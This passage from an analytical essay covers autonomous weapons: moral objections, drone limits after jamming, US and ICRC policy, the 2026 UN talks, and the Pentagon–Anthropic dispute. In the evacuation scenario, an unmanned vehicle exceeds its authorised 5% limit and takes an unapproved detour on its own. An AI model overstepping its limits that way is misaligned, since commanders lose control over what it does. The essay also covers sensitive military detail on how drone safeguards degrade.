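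Filler also wants systems to keep tamper-proof records of who authorised what, but warns that records only provide evidence and do not by themselves ensure accountability. For a drone that sends back no data before it explodes, the useful records are those people make before launch.

### No ruling yet

No court or military tribunal appears to have ruled on who is responsible for harm done by a weapon that chose its own target. The closest cases are the military inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, one of which recommended a reprimand after a launcher in automatic mode fired without anyone approving the shot. Such inquiries don't set precedents that bind courts.

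The first criminal case would need a defendant whom the court could bring to trial and evidence of what that person knew. In a war between states, the defendant is usually on the other side of the front. A national court is therefore more likely than an international one to try the first case, perhaps against a captured drone operator, who may well hold a junior rank such as sergeant.

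## Is it wrong to let a machine decide even if it decides well?

The dispute over blame starts from a mistake, such as the drone strike on an ambulance, but some critics would object even to autonomous weapons that made very few mistakes. To test that objection, suppose the armed vehicle on the lieutenant's street wrongly shoots one civilian for every three that soldiers would, and everybody accepts these figures. The vehicle correctly identifies the enemy gunner in the third-floor window, whom the law allows it to kill, and fires.

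### Dignity

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that a machine ought not to make such decisions, however well it makes them. In his view, killing somebody is arbitrary unless a person has considered that particular life and judged that there is good enough reason to take it. The vehicle has classified the gunner correctly but has not considered what the gunner's death would mean. If a machine recognises fighters better than people do, Asaro would have it advise a soldier, who then decides.

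Asaro compares this with a trial. Defendants have a right to question a rule and how a court applies it, and to put their case to somebody who can understand it. So he would not let software replace judges even if it were more accurate. The comparison suits some killings better than others. An officer working through a list of names has time to ask whether a name belongs there. The gunner in the window would get no hearing from a human opponent either, because a soldier who sees a muzzle flash fires back within a second or two.

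Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, made a similar argument in a 2013 report. If letting machines decide whom to kill is wrong in itself, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify it. A person has to make the decision and bear the moral burden of each death, which machines cannot do because they "lack morality and mortality". Heyns wanted to preserve a moment of deliberation where feasible, a weaker demand than Asaro's, which covers every use of lethal force. Some governments later took up Heyns's reasoning in UN weapons talks, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018).

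### Respect between enemies

*Robots and Respect* (Sparrow, 2016) starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that soldiers owe their enemies a kind of personal acknowledgement even while trying to kill them. On this view, a soldier who checks whether somebody is a civilian recognises that the person might have a right not to be attacked. If a machine chooses the target, nobody gives the person targeted that recognition.

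Sparrow himself sees a problem with this. The vehicle may be only a tool, in which case the relationship is between the gunner and the officer who sent the vehicle. An officer who launches a cruise missile doesn't know who is at the other end either. So Sparrow argues instead from what the choice of weapon expresses. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no pain, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for their humanity, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. Sparrow argues that since most people find the idea of killer robots repugnant, sending one expresses contempt in the same way. He concedes that this makes the case against autonomous weapons "much weaker than critics might prefer", though he thinks it still justifies a ban.

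An argument from custom is fragile because customs change. Michael Horowitz found in a 2016 survey experiment that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when the weapons would protect US troops. If armies used autonomous weapons for twenty years and the public came to accept them, Sparrow's objection would weaken, which is odd for an objection that the weapons are evil in themselves. Sparrow replies that people came to see chemical weapons as evil only after a long argument. But the suffering chemical weapons cause was a reason to ban them whatever people thought at the time.

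### Do soldiers meet the standard?

*The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) argues that these objections compare machines with an idealized soldier. Few people in a firefight think about the value of the life they are taking, because they are trying to survive. Heller quotes a drone pilot who compared the work to a video game.

Heller also argues that armies have long killed without recognising anybody, so if that is wrong, most killing in modern war is wrong too. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, can hunt for any submarine within range instead of one that a person has picked out. Artillery crews shell an area without aiming at anyone in particular, and a bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the people below. Heller adds that the machine doesn't really decide, since it carries out targeting rules that people gave it.

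This shows that critics are inconsistent if they object only to autonomous weapons, but they could respond by objecting to more weapons. Sparrow notes that many people are also uneasy about landmines and anonymous long-range killing. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, and Heyns thought one reason was that a mine kills without anyone deciding on that death. Soldiers' failure to meet a standard also doesn't show that the standard is mistaken. The drone pilot could have thought about the person on the screen, which the vehicle can never do. But an ability that the killer doesn't use is worth very little to the gunner.

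Much of Heller's article describes how badly people judge under stress. In an Army study of 2,000 soldiers, a quarter could not hit six targets out of ten in a simulation of combat. In another study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as fighters. These findings make it more believable that a machine could make fewer mistakes than people, but Asaro's objection would apply even if it did.

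Heller accepts that nobody can refute a person who values dignity above lives, but he can ask how many lives that would lose. He cites the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. Even they allow that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might outweigh their objection. Anyone who treats dignity as a veto has to accept 9,000 more deaths in that case. It seems more reasonable to treat dignity as a serious consideration that a large saving of life can outweigh.

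*Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) argues that the weapons' defenders are also guilty of idealisation, since they often have an abstract and flattering picture of the machines. It also argues that autonomous killing dehumanises the people who carry it out, because official authorisation and routine wear down their restraint. That could happen to an operator who launches twenty accurate drones a day, but researchers would have to test this psychological claim.

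### Mercy

Error rates count breaches of the rules but not the times when soldiers hold back although the law would let them fire. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, has described a girl of five or six who circled his team on an Afghan hillside with her goats while reporting its position to Taliban fighters by radio. She was arguably taking a direct part in the fighting, which would have made her a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her. A machine that applied only the law might have fired. In the United Nations report, Heyns worried about replacing soldiers with machines that meet the law's minimum standards but cannot exceed them.

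Suppose that in a month of fighting, soldiers would wrongly kill 30 civilians and spare 40 fighters they could lawfully have shot. Machines in their place would wrongly kill 10 civilians and spare none of the fighters. The machines would make a third as many errors, but 20 more people would die. Whether that is worse depends on how much weight the lives of enemy fighters deserve. The real numbers are unknown because armies don't count the shots that soldiers choose not to fire.

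Heller replies that the law doesn't require compassion, that anger and stress do more harm in combat than compassion does good, and that compassion can itself lead to bad outcomes. Taliban fighters did reach Scharre's hillside soon after the girl left. Mercy is also unreliable. In the trenches of the First World War, the poet Robert Graves once had a bathing German soldier in his sights. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German.

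A programmer can build in some restraint by making the machine's rules stricter than the law, for instance by forbidding it to fire at children. That would have protected the girl, but probably not the man in the bath, because a programmer has to think of each case beforehand. Mercy matters most in cases nobody foresaw, which is a good reason to keep somebody who can call off a shot. But it doesn't show that the vehicle wronged the gunner, who was not owed mercy.

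### Fear, anger and the 2006 survey

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argues that a machine's lack of emotion is an advantage. It feels no fear or desire for revenge, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold fire until a target is confirmed. Arkin expects future machines to have better sensors than people and to combine information faster. He thinks they could also avoid the mistake the crew of the USS Vincennes made, which was to force new facts to fit an existing belief, and could report soldiers who break the rules.

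To show how low the human standard is, Arkin relies on the US Army's 2006 survey of troops in Iraq, which 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines answered anonymously.

| Answer, as Arkin reports it | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information | Well over a third | Well over a third |
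| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Did not agree that their leaders had made it clear not to mistreat non-combatants | Over a quarter | A third |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, meaning they had needlessly damaged property or hit or kicked somebody. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to say so.

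These answers are disturbing, and troops may well have under-reported their own misconduct. But most of the answers concern attitudes, and none gives a rate of unlawful killing to compare with a machine's. The answers about leaders also suggest a simpler remedy. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the Army responded by adding more on battlefield ethics to its courses for junior leaders. An unarmed robot with a camera could also record misconduct, so catching it doesn't require an autonomous weapon.

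Arkin's argument also leaves out the people who command the machine. A commander who regards every resident as an insurgent can tell it to attack the class "person", and it will do so without anger. Soldiers sometimes refuse. At My Lai in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and Vietnamese villagers and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they kept killing. Replacing soldiers with obedient machines would prevent massacres committed in rage, but not those ordered by a commander.

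### A duty to spare soldiers

In a 2010 article on drones, Strawser argued that it is wrong to order people to take unnecessary lethal risks, even for a just cause. If a robot could cross the street and find the gunner just as well, a lieutenant who sends a soldier instead wrongs that soldier. Some writers object that killing is honourable only if the killer also risks death. Heller answers that this standard would also condemn bomber crews and snipers, and that following it would lead to the deaths of soldiers who may not have chosen to fight.

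Strawser's principle has two limits. First, it covers only unnecessary risk. If a soldier at the door can tell a family from a group of fighters better than a robot can, sending the soldier helps protect the family and may be worth the risk. Second, remote control also keeps soldiers out of danger, so the duty to protect them supports autonomy only where remote control fails or is too slow.

### Retaking a city

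In a siege, the alternative to using a robot may be firing artillery rather than sending in a careful soldier. *Preventing Another Mosul*, a chapter written in about 2020, describes how Iraqi forces and their allies retook Mosul from Islamic State between October 2016 and July 2017. Islamic State kept residents in the city by force and used them as human shields. Elite Iraqi troops began by clearing the city with infantry and, by some accounts, suffered more than 50% casualties. The attackers then relied much more on artillery and air strikes. The chapter's best estimate is about 10,000 civilian deaths, though other estimates range from 7,000 to 40,000. About 1,400 Iraqi troops died, and the battle damaged or destroyed 65% of the housing.

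The chapter calls this a "hostage siege". It arises when the attackers care about the residents, the defenders neither care about them nor fear punishment, the residents cannot resist, and no higher authority can make the defenders surrender. The chapter proposes sending very large numbers of lightly armed robots through the doors first. An army can accept losing robots, so it would no longer need to flatten buildings to protect its troops. Some robots would have to choose their own targets because walls and jamming cut radio links. The chapter argues that even a robot with a machine gun and no ability to tell people apart would be no more indiscriminate than a 500-pound bomb, and would leave the building standing.

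That comparison leaves out how many buildings each method affects. Suppose a district has 10,000 buildings with five civilians in each, and fighters hold 500 of them. If bombing those 500 buildings kills 60% of the civilians inside, 1,500 die. Robots that clear the district house by house meet all 50,000 civilians, so they kill fewer than the bombs only if they shoot less than 3% of them. Robots that shot everyone would kill far more civilians than the bombing, unless the army already knew which buildings the fighters held.

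The claim also assumes that robots can climb stairs and cross rubble under fire, and that an army can afford enough of them. The failure of Ukraine's attack with 28 armed robots suggests that this is not yet true. The claim further assumes that commanders would use the robots instead of shelling, and that the defenders would not respond by killing more residents. Morgue records list 9,606 civilian dead in Mosul. Islamic State killed about a third of them, the attackers' bombardment killed about another third, and it is not known who killed the rest. Robots that replaced all the bombardment and harmed no civilians would have prevented about 3,200 of those deaths, or 6,400 if the bombardment also caused every unexplained death.

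If all these assumptions held, the residents would presumably prefer the robots. Sparrow discusses a similar claim about Pakistani civilians who preferred drone strikes to ground operations by their own army. He argues that a choice between two threats is not real consent. That seems right, but a preference between them is still good evidence about which threat is worse.

The dignity objection is weak here because a gun crew ten kilometres away gives the family in a collapsed house no more recognition than a robot would. Asaro could answer that soldiers should steer the robots, and he would be right wherever the control links work. Where the links fail and the army would otherwise use shells, anyone who rules out autonomous robots has to defend the extra deaths that shelling would cause.

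### Who comes out of the rubble first?

After the battle, unarmed robots might search the same buildings for survivors. Suppose software finds two people alive under a collapsed house, has only one digging machine, and chooses whom to free first, though the other may die waiting. Asaro suggests that arguments like his might apply to automated decisions to deny healthcare. The United Nations report extends the demand for human decisions to "other grave consequences" besides death, but points out that rescue robots do not decide to kill.

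The gunner has a right not to be shot unless somebody can justify it, whereas the buried people have a right only to fair treatment, not to be rescued first. If their needs are equal, tossing a coin is fair, even though a coin understands nothing about death. In the United States, a computer already uses a published formula to rank patients for each donated organ, although doctors can turn down an offer. But nobody thinks a coin toss could justify shooting the gunner. So whether the decider must understand what a death means depends largely on whether the decision is one to kill.

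Asaro's comparison with a trial applies better. People trapped under rubble have no time to appeal, but a city can publish its rule and let people challenge it before an earthquake or a war, and relatives can ask afterwards how the software applied it. Sparrow's concern about respect applies only in part. A rule that always puts foreigners last is equally contemptuous of them whether software or a human sergeant applies it.

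The argument from mercy applies mostly to killing, because a rescuer has no lawful attack to hold back from. Compassion still matters to someone trapped in the dark, who may badly want to hear a human voice, but a person can talk to them while software decides the order of digging. Compassion can also lead rescuers to dig in a bad order, if a crying child draws them away from two people too weak to call out.

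The duty to avoid needless risk is stronger in rescue than in combat, because sending a machine into an unstable building threatens no enemy. By a commonly quoted count, 135 rescuers died after the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City. The case for letting the better decision-maker decide is stronger too. If 100 people are trapped, and people's choices would save 60 while the software's would save 70, ten more people die if a human must choose. But this assumes that saving more people is always better. Rescuers who could free either one child or two people in their eighties may disagree about that, and they couldn't settle which rule to give the machine by comparing survival rates.

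## Which rules and designs keep human judgement in force?

A commander who can't approve each strike can still make some of the decisions before launch, such as what kind of target a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. The commander can also keep the weapon away from places with civilians and retain the power to recall it. Some of these limits hold up much better than others if the radio link is lost.

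### Thirty minutes over a city block

Suppose the platoon's captain wants to destroy a truck-mounted rocket launcher somewhere in a city block 200 metres square. Scouts report that the residents have left. The captain sends a drone with two small bombs to search for 30 minutes and attack only what its detector labels "rocket launcher". An officer watches the video and can cancel any attack. After ten minutes, jamming cuts the link between the officer and the drone.

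| Limit | Setting | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Rocket launchers only | Works as well as the detector does, but nobody can correct a wrong label |
| Area | One block, 200 metres square | Works while the drone knows where it is |
| Duration | 30 minutes | Works, because the clock is on board |
| Number of strikes | Two | Works, because the drone has only two bombs |
| Civilians | None in the block | Depends on an ageing report and on what the drone's camera detects |
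| Recall | The officer can cancel | Fails, unless the drone treats losing the link as an order to stop |

The number of bombs a drone carries is the most dependable limit, because a software error cannot give a drone with two bombs a third. But the limit applies to each drone separately, so an army that launches a hundred of them can still make 200 mistaken strikes.

The area limit is only as reliable as the drone's navigation. An enemy who jams the radio will often jam satellite navigation too, and the drone then has to estimate its position from its own movement. At ten metres a second, it would cover 12 kilometres in the remaining 20 minutes, and an error of 1% of that distance would put it 120 metres off, more than half the width of the block. It could correct the error by matching its camera's view to stored pictures, but shelling may have made those pictures out of date.

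The civilian limit is the most perishable. Suppose the video showed an empty block when the link failed, and residents come back at random, one every ten minutes on average. The chance that the block is still empty t minutes later is

e^(−t/10),

which is 61% after five minutes and 14% after 20, when the drone's time runs out. To be 90% sure that nobody has returned, the captain would have to end the mission about one minute after losing the link. In a stretch of trenches where one resident returns a day, the block would still be empty after 20 minutes with a probability of about 99%. So a time limit restricts more than how long the drone flies. It also restricts how far the facts can drift from the ones the captain considered, and 30 minutes can be far too long in one place and needlessly short in another.

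The captain can preserve the power of recall by reversing the signal, so that the drone attacks only while it receives permission. Any jammer can then stop it from attacking, and the launcher may fire on the platoon in the meantime. As a compromise, the captain can let the drone finish an attack the officer has already approved but not start a new one. The captain can also tighten the other limits as soon as the link fails, for example by allowing only two more minutes and forbidding any attack when the camera detects a person nearby. All these settings are judgements about how bad it is to miss a launcher compared with killing a resident, and the captain has to make them before knowing which will happen.

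### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon set out American policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the directive doesn't define "appropriate levels". CNAS (2023) calls the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations and notes that the revision left it unchanged.

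The vagueness is deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. It added that people can exercise judgement over the use of force by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The captain who chose the block, the target and the half hour could have exercised an appropriate level of judgement without seeing the launcher.

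Other parts of the directive are more specific. Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions. Under this rule, the drone over the city block may carry on for its remaining 20 minutes after losing its link, but it must break off if it can no longer determine whether it is inside the block, because it cannot get further instructions.

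Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the army fields them. Weapons that always leave the choice of target to a person are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft by attacking objects such as incoming missiles, provided they don't select people as targets. The approval covers only the uses the officials considered. Retraining the drone to attack the class "person", or moving it from open country to cities, could be a large enough change to require a new review. This rule is sensible because a detector that works well in a trench can fail in a town.

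The review has gaps. The deputy defence secretary can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. A later law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and how long it is expected to last, according to the legislation database AGORA. The directive excludes mines, cyber operations and unarmed vehicles. It also doesn't bind the CIA, as the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out, although the agency has played an active part in American drone strikes.

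### An order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on 3 September and no new text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to what the policy requires.

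Senator Ruben Gallego, a former Marine, objected within a week. Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally's people, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. This is a better reason for thorough testing than the general worry about mistakes, because an enemy who finds a weakness can exploit it repeatedly and at the worst moment.

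There are reasonable arguments for revising the directive regularly, since one that predates the use of language models in targeting may put its strictest checks in the wrong place. CSIS argues that the whole chain from sensor to strike should count as a weapon system. That would include software like Maven, which the directive's review of autonomous weapons largely misses because a person formally makes the decision. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions, though he agrees that people dispute what "autonomous weapons" means.

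Congress may also set a rule. In June, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep authority over lethal force with people. A law would be harder to rewrite in 90 days than a directive, but "authority" has the same problem as "appropriate", since the captain had authority over the drone throughout, including the 20 minutes when nobody could reach it.

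### What the Red Cross would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made a more definite proposal in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't adequately understand and predict, and any that attack people. It would allow the rest under restrictions that closely match the captain's list. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, for a limited time, in a limited area and on a limited scale. They could operate only where there were no civilians, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to step in or switch them off in time.

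The drone over the block meets these conditions for ten minutes, because a rocket launcher is military by nature, the residents have left and an officer is watching. When the link fails, supervision ends, so on a strict reading the mission should end too. The Russian drone that flew at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would not have met the conditions even before launch, because propane tanks are ordinarily civilian objects and there were people nearby.

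The ban on attacking people is the most contested part. It would apply even in trenches that civilians have left, where a mediocre detector would rarely mistake a civilian for a fighter. The ICRC's best answer is that fighters can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and detectors are poor at recognising either. Limiting attacks to objects such as rocket launchers avoids some of the hardest recognition problems, although a launcher's crew can still surrender. The limit also rules out some attacks that would have been lawful.

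A UN expert group worked on a possible text for several years. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes how, by 2025, the group had replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase adds "control" to the American idea of judgement but keeps the flexibility of "appropriate". A government could say that 20 minutes without supervision is appropriate in the context of jamming, while the ICRC's restrictions would give it much less room to do so.

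The group adopted its report in September 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls the report heavily watered down and says the United States and Russia gradually weakened it. Løvold supports a treaty and judges the report by that aim. But Julien Thöni of Switzerland, the diplomat who chaired the next conference, gave Løvold's view some support in November when he said the coming talks should work out which weapons the law forbids and which it only regulates. The ICRC's proposal starts with that division.

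### The night "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The expert group reports to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At their review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

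Løvold reports that early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. According to Jurist, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Little of the proposal survived, by Løvold's account.

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | To negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
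| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The expert group will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it will be binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes Thöni as saying that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Løvold blames both powers in his title, but he names only Russia as refusing the final wording. Delegates told him that Russia's representatives said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

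Russia says existing law already covers these weapons. In a 2024 paper for the expert group, which Jurist cites, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. In a 2018 paper, it argued that autonomy could reduce civilian harm, for instance if weapons aimed more accurately or switched themselves off after missing their target.

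The states that wanted a protocol, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, replied that nobody wrote the laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind. Pakistan said the conference's choice "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules. Switzerland defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion.

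Russia is right that existing law applies. A petrol station is protected from attack whether a pilot or a computer steers the drone, and a new protocol would not have stopped a government that ignored the old rules. But existing law doesn't specify how long a weapon may search alone or how old the captain's information may be. A protocol could set common limits for armies, as a speed limit does for drivers who already have a general duty to drive safely.

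The American argument is also weaker against the ICRC's proposal than against a total ban, because the proposal would still allow a weapon that aims accurately at a rocket launcher or one that switches itself off. The argument is strongest when the choice is between an autonomous weapon and artillery, as in a siege, because a ban on using autonomous weapons against people could then remove the less destructive option.

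A treaty would be hard for both sides to verify. An inspector can count a drone's bombs and measure its battery, but its target list and search area are set in software that its owner can change in seconds. The limit the ICRC cares about most, on attacking people, is therefore among the hardest to check from outside. A treaty could still affect what companies build and what officers consider normal.

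Supporters could now negotiate a treaty outside the convention that doesn't need everyone's consent, as Løvold suggests. Canada and others did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, after talks under the convention had failed to produce a ban. Most states joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not, and five European states that border Russia have since left because they fear an invasion. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably attract the states that least need persuading. It might still change how other states behave, since exporters and allied armies would have to take its rules into account.

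### Control or command?

The arguments over wording reflect two ideas about what a person should do while a machine works. The older is meaningful human control. Hepworth and colleagues report that its definitions share four features: operators have enough training and information to decide well; they have the means and time to step in; engineers have tested the system until its behaviour is predictable and reliable; and somebody is accountable for the system from design to retirement.

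The captain's drone can keep three of these features after jamming, but the captain can no longer step in. Hepworth and colleagues consider this a reason to look for an alternative to control. They argue that constant supervision needs a radio link, which the enemy can attack, and that it removes the speed armies want from autonomous machines. Their objection is strongest against a strict version of control. A looser version, which counts limits set before launch as part of control, doesn't need a permanent link.

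Their alternative, meaningful human command, borrows from "mission command", the way many Western armies direct people. Under this approach, which goes back to the 19th-century Prussian army, a superior explains a task's purpose, the intended result and the limits, and leaves the method to the subordinate. Kate Devitt had used the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a related idea. She compared a commander's instructions to an advance care directive, in which patients say what doctors should do if they can no longer speak for themselves.

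Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their model with a hypothetical evacuation. An explosion leaves a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery. Enemy air defences make a helicopter rescue too dangerous, so the commander sends an unmanned ground vehicle, speaking to it in ordinary language. The vehicle offers three routes. The first is fast but crosses open ground, the second runs under trees and may have obstacles, and the third is well hidden but steep and slow.

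The commander chooses the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. It must report at once if its exposure rises above normal limits. If leaving the route adds more than 5% to total travel time, it must "notify me with a recommendation". The vehicle repeats the order back and leaves.

The vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2% to 3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. A detour would add 7%, so the vehicle reports this to the commander, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway. Partway through, the commander receives a message and approves, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

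### Can a machine understand intent?

The order in this scenario is ambiguous. Read literally, it means the vehicle must notify the commander of a long detour but need not wait for an answer. Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless treat 5% as the limit of the vehicle's authority and describe the detour as "originally unapproved". A human driver might know from months of working with this commander which reading was right, or might ask before leaving.

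The scenario also doesn't say whether the detour's 7% delay includes the 3% slowdown. If it does, a 40-minute journey takes nearly three minutes longer. If it doesn't, the total delay is 10%, or four minutes, which is twice the 5% threshold. A programmer would have to settle this. A vehicle that measured each change separately could also make five delays of 4% without reporting any of them.

These are problems of wording, which practice and better orders could fix. Understanding intent is harder because it means noticing when following the words no longer serves the commander's purpose. Suppose the soldier's blood pressure collapses ten minutes from the hospital, and an open road would save four minutes. The order puts concealment ahead of speed. If concealment was meant only to protect the soldier, the vehicle should probably take the road. But the commander also wanted to protect the rest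 of the unit, and a vehicle in the open might reveal the unit's position. A planner with a fixed penalty for exposure would apply it whatever the soldier's condition, unless somebody had made the penalty depend on blood pressure.

A modern language model could do much better than that. It can take a spoken order, list the purposes behind it and explain why they now conflict. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine doesn't understand as a person does, but say it can have a "functional model" of the mission, its limits and the commander's intent. In 2020, Robert Bunker gave a mixed verdict on whether machines could follow a commander's intent, carry out mission orders or show initiative. Hepworth and colleagues answer yes to all three, provided that initiative stays within bounds.

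Their evidence for the change is mostly the scenario, in which the vehicle succeeds because they wrote it that way. They also acknowledge that researchers usually measure shared understanding by questioning the people, and have not defined it for the machine. For an army, though, whether the vehicle shares its commander's understanding matters less than whether it does what the commander would have wanted when something unexpected happens. Testers could measure that by giving the same orders and surprises to vehicles and to experienced soldiers, including cases where following an order literally would defeat its purpose. Commanders could then judge the decisions without knowing whether a soldier or a vehicle had made them. Each vehicle would need to repeat the test many times, and even then the results would not show whether the commander's intent was good.

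The scenario also involves an unarmed vehicle. When its link fails, the vehicle relaxes some of its limits so that it can still save the soldier, which is reasonable when doing so uses a few minutes and some battery power. If the captain's drone did the same, it might extend its search into the next block because the launcher was not in the first. An army that wants to command both machines by intent should therefore separate the limits a machine may trade against each other, such as delay and fuel, from those it may never cross, such as the target list and the boundary. When the link fails, the first kind can loosen, but on a weapon the second kind should stay fixed or tighten.

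Hepworth and colleagues present command as a way to keep people accountable, because armies already know how to hold commanders to account. The earlier difficulties over liability remain. Command also depends on a subordinate who can refuse. Human subordinates have a duty to disobey a clearly unlawful order, but the evacuation scenario does not test whether the vehicle would do so.

### When the supplier sets the limit

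Companies can also limit what armies do with their software. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers of AI models to accept "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to remove the terms restricting Claude's use for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* describes how months of negotiations failed and a $200 million contract collapsed.

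The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed because the law permits uses of Claude that Anthropic's terms did not. Neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve each strike, so "any lawful use" can include an autonomous weapon that has passed the Pentagon's review. Anthropic's terms did not prevent Central Command from using Claude to sort intelligence for strikes on Iran, for which people made the formal decisions.

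In March the Pentagon used two separate laws to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy could use for spying or sabotage. President Trump also banned the company from the whole government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued, and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, and that the government punished it for its views, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations, and he and Trump accused it of endangering American lives through ideological posturing.

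The courts have divided. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. She found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

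On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an important operation. Because the rulings concern different laws, one designation remained in force and the other remained struck down. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full appeals court to review the decision.

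The court's worry about a sudden shutdown is serious, but it applies less to a restriction both sides know about than to one they discover during a battle. If a supplier states in advance that its model will not choose targets for an autonomous weapon, a planner can use something else. The Pentagon's own directive also requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that misbehave. An army needs to know beforehand when a model will stop, and testing can partly establish this.

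A stronger objection to limits set by suppliers is that voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. A company might restrict a use that most people would want, or drop a restriction because a contract was worth enough. But the supplier often knows better than the customer how its model fails, and an army should want a manufacturer to warn it not to use a detector on ambulances. Anthropic's argument about reliability is a warning of this kind. It would no longer apply if tests showed that the models had become reliable enough, though the company's argument about surveillance still would.

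A supplier's limits on how its product is used work only where the supplier can see the use or the army has no alternative. Anthropic could act against the Russian group writing software for a drone swarm because the group was using Anthropic's coding tool. It could not have seen a downloaded model running on a drone. The drones near Zaporizhzhia carried small computers that anyone can buy, and recognising a propane tank doesn't require a highly capable model. Suppliers' terms can matter more for software that combines intelligence and proposes targets, because armies want the best models for that work and often run them through the companies that made them.

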